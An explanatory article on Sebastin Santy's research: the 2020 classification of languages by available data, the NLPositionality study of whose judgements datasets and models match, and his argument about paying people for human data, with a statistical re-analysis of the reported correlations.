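# Sebastin Santy and NLPositionality: whose views language datasets and models reflect

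## Who is Sebastin Santy, and how did he come to ask whom language technology serves?

Sebastin Santy researches human-computer interaction and natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with software for human language. He is best known as first author of *NLPositionality* (2023). For that study, volunteers from 87 countries re-labelled items from two datasets, and Santy and his co-authors measured which groups of people gave labels that most closely matched the original ones and the output of several models. In 2020 he was joint first author of a paper that sorted the world's languages into classes by how much data exists for each, and other researchers still use those classes.

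Much of NLP depends on labels that people supply, such as "hate speech" or "it's okay". These labels are annotations, and the people who supply them are annotators. Annotators bring to the task a perspective shaped by their identity, background and experience, which social scientists call positionality. Santy and his co-authors extended the term to datasets and models, reasoning that people's judgements went into them.

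Santy studies design bias, a difference in how well a system works for different groups that results from its makers' choices. A captioning system that fails on women's voices has a design bias. A model that links the word "nurse" with women has a social bias, though it may work equally well for every user. Researchers can look for stereotypes in a model's output alone, but to find a design bias they need to know who the users are and how well the system works for each group. The makers' surroundings often shape their choices, and those surroundings tend to be WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic), an acronym psychologists use for the populations on which much research is based.

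### Career

In 2018 Santy was a final-year undergraduate at BITS Pilani in India, writing his bachelor's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, according to his PyData speaker biography (*Sebastin Santy*). He then became a fellow at Microsoft Research India, where he worked on low-resource languages, for which little data exists. On his university page, Santy lists papers from those years about building and deploying language technology with the communities that speak these languages. He also lists an interactive machine translation system, shown at a conference in 2019, and a 2021 paper on translation as a "socio-technical system", with case studies of people and software translating together.

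He wrote that page as a second-year doctoral student at the University of Washington, where Katharina Reinecke advised him. Reinecke runs a lab that studies how technology can disadvantage people unlike the small groups that made it, and she often uses LabintheWild, a website that runs experiments with unpaid volunteers. In the summer of 2022, Santy interned with the Mosaic team at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. Maarten Sap, who became a co-author of *NLPositionality*, lists Santy on his CV among the research interns and master's students he advised. An early version of the paper went to a 2023 workshop on cross-cultural questions in NLP, according to Reinecke's CV (2023).

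Since then he has co-written papers on images and captions across languages, which are listed in ML Anthology's entry *Santy, Sebastin*. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what motivates people to contribute data, still lists him at the University of Washington. It is unclear where he works at the end of 2026.

### Sorting the world's languages

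*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) opens by comparing two unnamed languages, which it identifies at the end as Dutch and Somali. Both are official languages, and Dutch has less than twice as many native speakers as Somali (about 29 million to 18 million). But Dutch has about 35 times as many datasets in two large catalogues of language data (69 to two) and more than 350 times as many Wikipedia articles (two million to 5,500).

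Pratik Joshi, Santy and Amar Budhiraja contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote at Microsoft Research India with Kalika Bali and Monojit Choudhury. They presented it at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference in the field. In the slides for a talk on the paper, Joshi and colleagues show what the numbers mean for a user by machine-translating "The tiger moved across the grass" into Dutch and Somali, then back into English. The sentence came back intact from Dutch but became "Beans moved on grass" when translated back from Somali.

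They sorted languages by how much labelled and unlabelled data each had. They measured labelled data by the number of datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) and the European Language Resources Association (ELRA), and unlabelled data by the number of Wikipedia pages. They kept the two separate because older systems needed labelled examples in every language, while the multilingual models then arriving, such as Google's mBERT, trained first on raw text and needed labels only for final tuning. This change improved the prospects of languages with plenty of text but few labels, while languages with neither fell further behind.

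Each dataset counted as one unit, whatever its size. Joshi and colleagues defended this on the grounds that tasks need different amounts of data. At the time, competitive translation took millions of examples and question answering about 100,000. The team then plotted every language on the two axes and drew boundaries around the clusters to form six classes, without giving numerical cut-offs. The counts below are theirs and cover 2,485 languages.

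| Class | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the Left-Behinds | Virtually none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1, the Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labels | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2, the Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3, the Rising Stars | Much text, too few labels | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
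| 4, the Underdogs | Text to rival class 5, fewer labels | 18 | 1.6 billion | Dutch, Korean |
| 5, the Winners | Much of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

Dutch, for example, is in class 4 because it has about as much text as the Winners, with two million articles, but less labeled data, with 69 datasets. At the other end, classes 0 and 1 together include 97% of the languages and about two billion speakers.

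The shortage also affects which kinds of grammar a system is trained on. Joshi and colleagues examined the possible values of 192 structural features, such as the order of object and verb, in a database of languages. Of 1,139 values, 549 occur in classes 0 to 2 but not in classes 3 to 5, so the training data of a system built on the better-supplied languages would not include them. Amharic, a class 2 language with 22 million speakers, has nine of these values, and a multilingual model matching English sentences with their Amharic translations had an error rate of 61%. For Arabic, a related language with none of these values, the error rate was 8%.

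That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Arabic also has far more data. In the same table, Kabyle has eight neglected values and an error of 39%, while Breton has seven and an error of 84%. With four hand-picked languages, we can't separate the effect of unfamiliar grammar from the effect of having little data.

### Measuring attention at conferences

Joshi and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers had widened or narrowed the gap, so they collected more than 44,000 papers from the main NLP conferences, journals and workshops, most of them going back to 1990. For each venue and year they built a grid with a row for every paper and a column for every language, and put a 1 wherever a paper mentioned a language. From the column totals they worked out each language's share of all mentions, *p*, and then the entropy of those shares:

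S = −Σ p ln p

S is 0 if every mention goes to one language, and ln *n* if mentions spread evenly over *n* languages. A higher S means a more even spread.

Entropy rose sharply in the 2010s at ACL, two of its sister conferences and LREC, a conference devoted to language resources. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the new interest in cross-lingual methods may be the cause. The trend is upward whichever logarithm is used to calculate entropy, but the absolute size of the rise is harder to determine. In their slides, they give ACL 2019 an entropy of 4.1 and equate it to about 16 languages, which is right if the logarithm has base 2. The formula in the paper uses a natural logarithm, which would make 4.1 equivalent to about 60 languages.

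A second measure compared how prominent the six classes were at each venue. They ranked languages by how often the venue's papers mentioned them, averaged the reciprocals of the ranks within each class, and inverted that average, so a lower number means a more prominent class. At ACL, the scores were 3 for class 5, 20 for class 4, 63 for class 3, 157 for class 2, 372 for class 1 and 725 for class 0.

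Some of that steep slope comes from the difference in class sizes. Even if a class of 2,191 languages held all of the top 2,191 ranks, it would score about 265, whereas seven languages in the top seven places would score 2.7. A fair comparison needs classes of similar size, such as class 2, with 19 languages, and class 4, with 18. Their scores of 157 and 20 show a real difference in attention. At LREC the same two classes scored 104 and 13, which supports the paper's conclusion that LREC was among the more inclusive venues. That conclusion does not hold for class 0, where LREC's score of 811 was worse than ACL's 725.

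They also studied who does research on each language. They trained a small model to predict words in a paper's title and abstract from its authors, its venue and the languages it mentions. This placed authors, venues and languages in a common space where neighbours share subject matter. Languages in class 0 tended to be close to a few authors who worked on little else, but some much larger languages had no such group. On a scale where 1 means a fully dedicated community, Burmese scored 0.02 and Igbo 0.13, though each has millions of speakers. Japanese, Mandarin, Turkish and Hindi all scored above 0.75.

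As a modest remedy, they proposed that conferences ask on submission and review forms whether a method applies to a range of languages. They feared that special tracks for low-resource languages would marginalize those languages further.

### How the classes have held up

The classes are based on two catalogues and one encyclopedia, and critics have mostly targeted these sources. In *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, Ranathunga and de Silva (2022) recreated the plot and then added the datasets on Hugging Face, a free platform for sharing models and data. Eighty-seven languages changed class, 84 of them upwards. Welsh moved from class 1 to class 3, and Azerbaijani from 1 to 4. The two catalogues, LDC and ELRA, charge for membership, which shuts out researchers with little money, and much data never reaches any shared collection. Ranathunga and de Silva found that five of 56 papers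 with new datasets at LREC in 2022 had used a public repository.

They also found problems within the list. "Sinhala" was in class 0 and "Sinhalese", the same language, was in class 1. Class 1 included both Gujarati, which has 56 million speakers and is in Google Translate, and Gorontalo, which has one million speakers and is not. Joshi and colleagues put Bengali in class 3 in a figure in the paper but in class 4 in their slides, so a language near a boundary can evidently be placed on either side.

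Later researchers have often kept the idea of classes but changed what they count. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for measuring raw text by Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, because Wikipedia is a poor guide to how much text a language has. *BYOL* (2026), a project for adding languages to large language models, treats the 2020 classes as a product of the time before such models and sets new tiers by the number of words in a cleaned web corpus. Its lowest tier ends at five million words and its highest begins at 100 billion. *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual search, still uses the 2020 classes but combines them into three groups: low-resource (0 to 2), middle (3) and high (4 and 5).

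In *ABAQUS*, the newest and most thorough check, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) score 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource: text corpora, models, benchmarks, parallel translations, grammars and dictionaries. Of these languages, 1,882 also have a class, and the scores match the order of the classes very well. When two languages come from different classes, the one in the higher class has the higher score 96.2% of the time. But the classes explain only 61% of the variation in scores, in large part because scores within class 0 range from 0 to 60. Joshi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was "probably impossible" to lift the languages in class 0 into the digital world, but 47.3% of them now have at least one digital resource. For those languages the 2020 view now looks too pessimistic, although a single entry in a web corpus may amount to very little text.

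So the classes are sound as a rough ranking of many languages, but a poor basis for deciding what any one language needs.

### The gap in 2026

On Massoud and Ahmadi's scale, 73.6% of languages score below 10, and 3,609 score zero. However, the largest web corpus in their index now covers 1,871 languages and the broadest model covers 1,849, up from about a hundred in 2020. Only 210 languages appear in any of the nine benchmarks they examined, so developers can list a language as covered when none of these benchmarks tests how well the model handles it.

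Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, go further and conclude that the divide is widening exponentially. They counted the models and datasets for each language on Hugging Face every December from 2020 to 2025. English gained as many as 50,000 models in a year, while a group of languages at the bottom, including Kuanyama and Wolaytta, gained about four each. Speaker numbers account for less than a third of the variation. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with 31 million.

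They acknowledge that their count measures effort, and it probably overstates how fast the gap is growing for users. The fifty-thousandth English model does little for English speakers, and one good multilingual model could do more for Igbo speakers than dozens of small ones. When they excluded multilingual systems, however, the concentration was even greater (the Gini coefficient, which is 1 when a single language has everything, rose from 0.91 to 0.97). Most languages depend on the makers of large general systems deciding to include them.

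### From languages to judgements

All of these measures treat a language as a single thing that technology either serves or neglects, and English ranks first on every one. Yet English speakers disagree about what counts as an insult or as acceptable behaviour, and a hate-speech dataset adds one to the English total whether students in Seattle or pensioners in Nairobi labelled it. Counting datasets therefore cannot show whose sense of offence a model has learned. To find that out, Santy and his co-authors next asked many different people to judge the same items and compared their answers with the existing labels.

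## How does NLPositionality measure whose views a dataset or model reflects?

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected new ratings from annotators who also described their own backgrounds. If one group's ratings follow the original labels more closely than another's, the dataset fits the first group's views better, at least on those items. The method needs only the items and the labels or outputs, so outsiders can apply it to a commercial system without access to its internals.

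### The two tasks

For the first task, social acceptability, they used Social Chemistry, a dataset of judgements about everyday behaviour. They kept only actions marked as controversial, where the original annotators expected about half the public to agree with the judgement. From these they sampled 300, with equal numbers for each moral theme, such as fairness or loyalty. Volunteers rated each action on a five-point scale from "It's very bad" to "It's very good".

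In the second task, volunteers labelled sentences as "hate speech", "not sure" or "not hate speech". The sentences came from Dynahate, a dataset that people wrote over several rounds to fool a classifier. Santy and colleagues sampled 300 sentences from the third and fourth rounds, in which the writers produced subtler, implicit hate. The original labels mark half of them as hateful, and those target different groups in equal proportions.

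| | Social acceptability | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Social Chemistry | Dynahate |
| Opened to the public | April 2022 | August 2022 |
| Items per volunteer | 25 | 15 |
| Participants | 612 | 484 |
| Annotations by May 2023 | 11,294 | 5,005 |
| Models compared | Delphi, GPT-4 | Perspective API, Rewire API, HateRoBERTa, GPT-4 |

Delphi is a research model for moral judgements. Google's Perspective API scores text for toxicity, Rewire API is a commercial hate-speech detector, and HateRoBERTa is a research classifier. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, answered both sets of questions with no examples in its prompt. Members of the team had helped make some of the datasets and models they tested. Sap co-wrote the papers behind Social Chemistry and HateRoBERTa, and Ronan Le Bras and Jenny Liang co-wrote the one on Delphi.

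The volunteers' task did not always match the models' task. Volunteers judged actions "from an ethical perspective", but Santy and colleagues asked GPT-4 how socially acceptable the actions were, and people can disapprove of things that society accepts. Perspective API may score a sentence as toxic because it contains swearing, whereas the volunteers' instructions listed a complaint about a "shitty camera" as probably not hateful. Some of the apparent distance between a model and a group may therefore come from the wording of the task.

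### What a volunteer did

LabintheWild advertised the first task with the question "Could you live with an AI and its morals?" and the second with "Do you and AI agree on what is hate speech?" After giving consent, volunteers stated the country where they had lived longest and whether they had taken the test before. They could also give their country of residence, age, gender, native language, religion and education, and people in the United States could give their ethnicity.

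Volunteers then read the instructions and started rating items. To help fill gaps, the software chose about a third of the items from those that nobody in the volunteer's demographic group had rated, and another third from those that someone in the group had. After each answer, volunteers saw how an AI and other people from their country had responded. At the end they learned how often they had agreed with the AI and with people like themselves.

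### From one rating to a group's score

One of the actions was "Telling a woman what to do". On a scale from −2 ("It's very bad") to +2 ("It's very good"), the mean rating was −0.38 among men, −0.33 among non-binary people and −1.33 among women. The means for men and non-binary people were closest to "It's okay", and the mean for women was closest to "It's bad".

The paper gives only the means and variances (a variance measures how widely ratings spread), but the individual ratings can be roughly worked out from these. The women's figures fit six ratings, four of "bad" and two of "very bad". The men's fit eight, with at least three of "okay". The non-binary figures fit just three, one "very bad", one "bad" and one "very good". Santy and colleagues write that men and non-binary people were more likely than women to say it was okay, but it seems that none of the three non-binary volunteers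 chose that answer. The researchers acknowledge that averaging can hide differences between individuals, as it seems to have done here.

Each group mean then becomes one point in a comparison across many items. Santy and colleagues pair the women's −1.33 with the original annotators' average for the same action, do likewise for every other action that women rated, and calculate Pearson's r:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

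Here x is the group's mean rating of an item, y is the original label or the model's output, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all items. The result is 1 if the points (x, y) all lie on a rising straight line, 0 if x and y have no linear relation, and −1 if the points all lie on a falling straight line.

Because the formula subtracts each side's own average, it ignores differences in overall severity. A group that rated every action one point lower than the original annotators would still get an r of 1. So a high r means that a group's ratings put items in much the same order as the dataset's labels. A moderation filter with a fixed cut-off could have a high r with a group and still leave up many posts that the group finds hateful.

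Some correlations will be strong by chance, and the more correlations a researcher calculates, the more of these there will be. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold for statistical significance by the number of tests. Santy and colleagues started from a threshold of 0.001 and divided it by 49, the number of demographic groups, to get about 0.00002. A correlation counts as significant only if unrelated ratings would produce one at least that strong less than once in 49,000 tries. Each group has eight correlations, three on the first task and five on the second, so there are 392 tests rather than 49, but with a threshold this low the difference hardly matters.

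The last step is to rank the groups within each category, such as age or religion, by their r. The significance test doesn't support this ranking, because it only tests whether a group's r differs from zero. Two groups can both have a highly significant r without good evidence that one agrees with the dataset more than the other.

Santy and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how much the members of a group agree with one another. It is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On social acceptability, alpha was 0.55 for women, 0.45 for men and 0.41 for non-binary people. On hate speech, it was 0.39, 0.37 and 0.48 respectively. People of the same gender evidently disagreed with one another a good deal.

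### Who took part

The paper's total of 1,096 annotators is the sum of the participants in the two tasks, so anyone who did both may count twice. Most of the ratings came from a few of the 87 countries. People who had lived longest in English-speaking countries gave 8,289 ratings on social acceptability and 4,025 on hate speech, about three-quarters of the total on each task.

To compare the rest, the team grouped countries into cultural spheres from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. They preferred these to continents because Asia, for example, includes both Japan and Saudi Arabia. But the spheres are also broad, and the African-Islamic one stretches from Albania to Indonesia and South Africa. Participants from that sphere gave only 316 ratings on the first task and 234 on the second. With so few ratings, the group's mean for an item is often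 one person's answer, which makes the group's correlations less reliable.

The volunteers were also mostly young. People under 30 gave more than three-quarters of the social-acceptability ratings that included the rater's age. Non-binary people gave 9% of the ratings that included the rater's gender, far more than their share of the population.

### Why use volunteers?

Much annotation takes place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, where most workers live in the United States or India. LabintheWild attracts a wider range of people, who take part as unpaid volunteers. In return, they learned how their judgements compared with those of an AI and of other people. Because the team had no wages to pay, it could leave the tasks open for more than a year, and it collected an average of 38 annotations a day.

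LabintheWild's *Previous findings* describes visitors from almost every country, many of whom enjoy comparing their results with other people's and honestly report being distracted. In more than 8,000 feedback messages from four experiments, many volunteers asked about the research or suggested improvements. Santy and colleagues cite earlier studies to support the claim that data from volunteers is as good as data collected in a laboratory and better than data from paid crowd workers. Reinecke, who co-founded LabintheWild, co-authored all of those studies, so independent confirmation would be useful. The evidence also mostly concerns whether volunteers pay attention, which doesn't show that their views are typical.

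### Pay, motivation and AI shortcuts

Santy later made a general case for relying on people's interest in a task. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* that heavy reliance on pay can lower the quality of human data. They first circulated the paper as *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* and later presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They base their argument on earlier research and report no new experiment.

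Its central evidence is an experiment, published in 1973 by the psychologist Mark Lepper and his colleagues, with preschool children who already liked to draw. As Santy and colleagues describe it, one group expected and received a reward for drawing, a second received a surprise reward, and a third received nothing. The first group's pictures earned slightly lower ratings. When the rewards stopped, those children also spent significantly less of their free time drawing than the others did, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. One explanation is that people infer their motives from their own behaviour, so a child who draws for a prize comes to think that the prize was the reason. Another is that a reward makes a free choice feel like an obligation.

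Santy and colleagues think paid platforms suffer from a similar effect. As workers lose interest, the people who hire them add pay and supervision, and the workers concentrate on finishing quickly. Breaking the work into tasks that take seconds makes this worse, because workers lose sight of its purpose. Careful labels are hard to tell from hasty ones, so workers can have a chatbot do the whole job with little risk. Santy and colleagues accept that AI help with grammar or phrasing can make workers more productive without harming the data.

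The drawing experiment supports only part of this argument. The children enjoyed drawing beforehand, and their interest fell after the rewards stopped. Few people label hate speech for pleasure, so they may have little interest for pay to reduce. A platform that keeps paying also never reaches the point when the children lost interest. Alston, Deryugina and Shurchkov (2025), in *Leaving Money on the Table*, describe "much disagreement" over how far money motivates study participants. Santy and colleagues accept that pay can increase effort and that small incentives can help people get started.

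Santy and colleagues suggest games as an alternative, since players accept the rules willingly and don't need to be paid. In the ESP Game of 2004, thousands of players tagged images together and produced millions of labels, which helped Google's image search get started. But the researchers know of no game that has supplied machine-learning data over the long term. Their examples of lasting success, including LabintheWild, come from other fields.

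They also concede that unpaid systems can skew who takes part, because money appeals to almost everyone, while curiosity and competition appeal more to some people and cultures. That is a serious problem for a study of whose views a dataset reflects, and the young, mostly English-speaking sample in NLPositionality suggests that the study had it.

No direct reply to the position paper seems to have appeared. The closest later evidence is *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Many respondents recommended short, meaningful and engaging tasks, as Santy would, but the few who discussed incentives also cited fair pay as one thing that discourages AI use. Volunteers take shortcuts too, since nine respondents admitted using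 generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which they had joined voluntarily. NLPositionality's participants are probably less likely to use AI, because clicking one of five answers is easier than consulting a chatbot.

### Weak points in the design

Santy and colleagues use demographic groups as a stand-in for beliefs, but they call the assumption that such groups are homogeneous "reductionist and limited". The modest alphas support this criticism. They suggest that later researchers record people's attitudes directly. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues take a related approach, inviting crowd workers to reflect on how their social position informs their annotations. Santy and colleagues also acknowledge that NLPositionality examines one trait at a time. If native and non-native English speakers differ, the analysis can't show whether the cause is country, religion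 or the difficulty of judging a subtle insult in a second language.

Volunteers might answer carelessly or dishonestly, but Santy and colleagues argue that people who want to learn about themselves have a reason to be truthful. They accept that the sample leaves out people without internet access and probably differs from people who would never take such a test. An invitation to compare one's morals with an AI's is also likely to attract people already interested in AI.

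The team chose contested items because items on which everyone agrees reveal little about differences between groups, so the study can't show how often groups disagree about ordinary items. The filter for Social Chemistry relied on the original annotators, largely White, college-educated American women, to decide which actions were controversial. An action they thought uncontroversial was excluded even if people in Jakarta would argue about it. The filter may therefore exaggerate disagreement among Americans while missing some disagreement between cultures.

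The feedback after each item was a more avoidable problem. Volunteers saw the AI's answer only after giving their own, but over 25 items they could learn how it tended to answer, and the advertisement had made agreeing with it the goal. Some may have shifted towards the AI's answers, and others may have enjoyed disagreeing with it. Seeing their compatriots' answers could also have made volunteers from the same country agree more, raising that country's alpha. The paper's limitations section discusses neither effect. The team could hardly have dropped the feedback, which was the volunteers' reward, but they could have shown it all at the end. If the records keep the order of the answers, it may still be possible to check for these effects by comparing the roughly 1,100 first ratings, one per volunteer and given before any feedback, with the later ones.

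## Whose views did the datasets and models match, and how firm is the result?

Santy and colleagues concluded that datasets and models agreed most with people who were Western, White, college-educated and young, and least with non-binary people and non-native English speakers. ACL gave their paper an Outstanding Paper Award in 2023.

The table shows Pearson's r for the main groups. A volunteer's country is the one where they had lived longest. Figures in parentheses were not statistically significant in the paper's test, so there may be no relation.

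| Group | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4, acceptability | Dynahate | Perspective API | GPT-4, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Confucian countries | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 | (0.47) | (0.28) | 0.52 |
| Protestant Europe | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.40 | (0.32) | (0.34) |
| Latin America | (0.45) | (0.41) | (0.47) | (0.39) | (0.10) | (0.17) |
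| Native English speakers | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| College education | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| PhD | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.48 | (0.19) | (0.31) |
| White (US only) | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Asian American | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Black (US only) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | (0.32) | 0.37 |
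| Latino (US only) | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.39 | (0.31) |
| Women | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Men | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Non-binary people | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 | (0.21) | 0.31 |
| Aged 20–30 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Aged 30–40 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.48 | (0.14) | (0.29) |

The results in the model columns are for 2023 systems and may not apply to current ones. They are also hard to compare with one another, because GPT-4 chose a category for each item while the specialised classifiers gave a probability score, and coarser answers, such as categories, tend to lower r.

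On this material, Perspective API's scores did not closely match any group's ratings, which matters more than the gaps between groups. Its correlation with the ratings of people from English-speaking countries was 0.33, meaning that the two share only about 11% of their variance (r squared). No group with more than 100 ratings exceeded 0.39. Weak correlations are unsurprising here because the sentences came from people trying to fool a classifier.

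### Where the headline fits badly

"English-speaking" would be a more accurate description of the views matched than "Western". On Social Chemistry, agreement was almost as high for people from Confucian countries (0.75) as for those from English-speaking countries (0.76), and well above that for Protestant Europe (0.65) and Catholic Europe (0.64). GPT-4's acceptability judgements agreed equally well with the Confucian and English-speaking groups (0.74), and when the team grouped volunteers by current residence, agreement was higher for Confucian countries (0.77) than for English-speaking ones (0.73). On the same task, GPT-4 agreed about as well with Muslims (0.72) as with Christians (0.73). English-speaking countries had a clear lead only on Dynahate, where Protestant Europe (0.40) and Catholic Europe (0.32) were far behind.

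The finding about White people applies only to the United States, the only country where volunteers could give their ethnicity. Even there, White volunteers had the lowest correlation (r) with Perspective API of any ethnic group, which Santy and colleagues call unexpected.

Agreement doesn't rise or fall steadily with education or age either. People with PhDs agreed less with both datasets than people who had finished only high school. Santy and colleagues write that people with professional-school education ranked lowest on the hate-speech task, but that group's agreement with Dynahate was the second highest of the six education groups (0.61). Among the larger age groups, volunteers in their twenties agreed most with both datasets, but those in their fifties agreed more than those in their thirties (0.69 to 0.66 on Social Chemistry and 0.57 to 0.48 on Dynahate).

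Some apparent exceptions rest on very few people. Santy and colleagues point to an r of 0.77 between Dynahate and people living in West and South Asia, and one of 0.75 between GPT-4 and people living in Baltic countries. The first is based on 21 ratings and the second on 14. Each volunteer rated up to 15 sentences, so two people could have supplied the first set and one person the second. The highest r in the study, 0.85, is between GPT-4 and people in their seventies on hate speech. It passed the significance test with 24 ratings, which two people could have supplied.

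The paper's examples of disagreement have the same problem. Asian, Black and Latino volunteers rated "Justice for yellow man lol" as hate speech, while White volunteers are listed as "not sure". But the White group's mean of 0.33 and variance of 1.33 fit just three ratings, two of "hate speech" and one of "not hate speech", so it seems none of the three was unsure.

### Do datasets resemble their annotators?

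Santy and colleagues also observed that each dataset agreed well with people like those who first labelled it. Social Chemistry's annotators were largely White, college-educated American women in their thirties. Dynahate's were mostly White British women aged 18 to 29 who were native English speakers.

The match is only partial. Ethnicity fits both datasets, and so does nationality if "English-speaking" is close enough to American or British. Gender fits neither. Women's correlation with Social Chemistry was 0.74 and men's was 0.73, while men's correlation with Dynahate was slightly higher than women's. Age fits Dynahate, but volunteers in their thirties agreed less with Social Chemistry than those in their teens, twenties or fifties.

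The features that do fit are also those of the largest groups of volunteers, and large groups have an advantage in this method, as the next two sections explain. Annotators plausibly influence a dataset, but two datasets are too few to separate that influence from the effect of group size. The study also didn't measure the views of the researchers who built the datasets, although the paper's argument begins with their influence.

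### Why the significance tests don't settle it

The paper's tests compare each group's correlation (r) with zero, not with another group's, so they can't show that the gap on Dynahate between native speakers (0.70) and non-native speakers (0.46) is statistically significant.

A group that fails the test can show stronger agreement than one that passes. With Perspective API, White volunteers passed at 0.29 and Black volunteers narrowly failed at 0.32. The test is easier to pass with more rated sentences, and White volunteers had rated more. The parentheses in the table therefore mark limited evidence, which may or may not go with weak agreement.

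### Why small groups score lower

Suppose most members of a group think an action is bad, but only two of them rate it. The average of those two ratings could easily be "okay". Random errors like this pull r towards zero, so a small group can seem to disagree with a dataset simply because it is small.

Psychologists have a standard correction for this. They first estimate the reliability of a group's averages, R, from the number of ratings per item, k, and the agreement between raters, for which Krippendorff's alpha (α) can serve:

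R = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

They then divide r by the square root of R. Santy and colleagues don't make this correction, but their tables contain almost everything it needs. The tables omit how many items each group rated, but that number can be calculated from r and its p-value (the chance of a correlation at least that strong if there were no relation). The published p-values have already been multiplied by 49 to account for the number of groups, so they must first be divided by 49.

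Latin Americans appear to have rated about 55 of the 300 Social Chemistry actions, so their 281 ratings average about 5.1 per action. With an α of 0.33, the reliability of their average ratings (R) is about 0.72. Dividing their r of 0.45 by the square root of R, 0.85, gives a corrected r of 0.53. People from English-speaking countries gave about 28 ratings per action, so the correction raises their r only from 0.76 to 0.77.

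The correction has to use the number of actions each group rated. Baltic volunteers seem to have rated about 41, which gives a corrected r of 0.87. Spreading their ratings over all 300 actions would give an r of almost 1.5, which is impossible. The same shortcut would give Latin America a corrected r of about 0.80 and eliminate the gap.

The next table applies the correction to both datasets. These are rough estimates, and differences of a few hundredths mean nothing.

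| Group | Social Chemistry, reported → corrected | Dynahate, reported → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.47 → 0.72 |
| African-Islamic countries | 0.54 → 0.73 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Protestant Europe | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.50 |
| Latin America | 0.45 → 0.53 | 0.39 → 0.71 |
| Native English speakers | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
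| Non-native speakers | 0.62 → 0.67 | 0.46 → 0.57 |
| White (US only) | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.76 |
| Asian American | 0.66 → 0.72 | 0.57 → 0.69 |
| Black (US only) | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.56 → 0.82 |
| Latino (US only) | 0.62 → 0.75 | 0.43 → 0.64 |
| Women | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.63 → 0.69 |
| Men | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.65 → 0.73 |
| Non-binary people | 0.60 → 0.72 | 0.57 → 0.73 |

### Which gaps survive

The gap between native and non-native speakers is the most firmly supported. It shrinks by roughly a quarter to a third but remains on both datasets, and it is based on far more people than most of the other gaps. Non-native speakers gave 2,157 ratings on the first task and 1,020 on the second, which would take at least 87 and 68 volunteers, respectively, if each took the test once.

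Dynahate also remains much more closely aligned with the views of people from English-speaking countries than with those of people from Protestant Europe. This may be the same finding as the one about native English speakers, since most people from English-speaking countries are native speakers and most people from Protestant Europe are not.

However, the language gap mostly disappears for two of the models, GPT-4 and Perspective API. GPT-4's corrected r on acceptability is 0.72 with native speakers and 0.69 with non-native speakers, and on hate speech it is the same for both groups. Perspective API aligns slightly more with non-native speakers.

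The claim about non-binary people is much less well supported. They had the lowest r of the three gender groups in all eight of the paper's comparisons, but they also gave the fewest ratings. After correction, their r is close to that of men and women on Social Chemistry and level with that of men on Dynahate. A gap remains for GPT-4 on acceptability (0.66, against 0.75 for women and 0.72 for men) and for Perspective API, so some models may still serve non-binary people less well.

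Ethnic gaps on Social Chemistry almost disappear too. On Dynahate, Black volunteers move from third to first among the four groups in the table. This shift is a reason to distrust the ranking altogether, because Black volunteers gave fewer than two ratings per sentence.

Latin America still has the lowest corrected r on Social Chemistry. Random variation in which 55 actions were rated probably can't explain the whole gap, since it puts a range of roughly 0.21 to 0.64 around the reported 0.45. But the ratings could come from as few as a dozen people, and the Latin American sphere also includes the Philippines and Trinidad and Tobago. On Dynahate, where Latin Americans gave only 65 ratings, their corrected figure is close to that of English-speaking countries.

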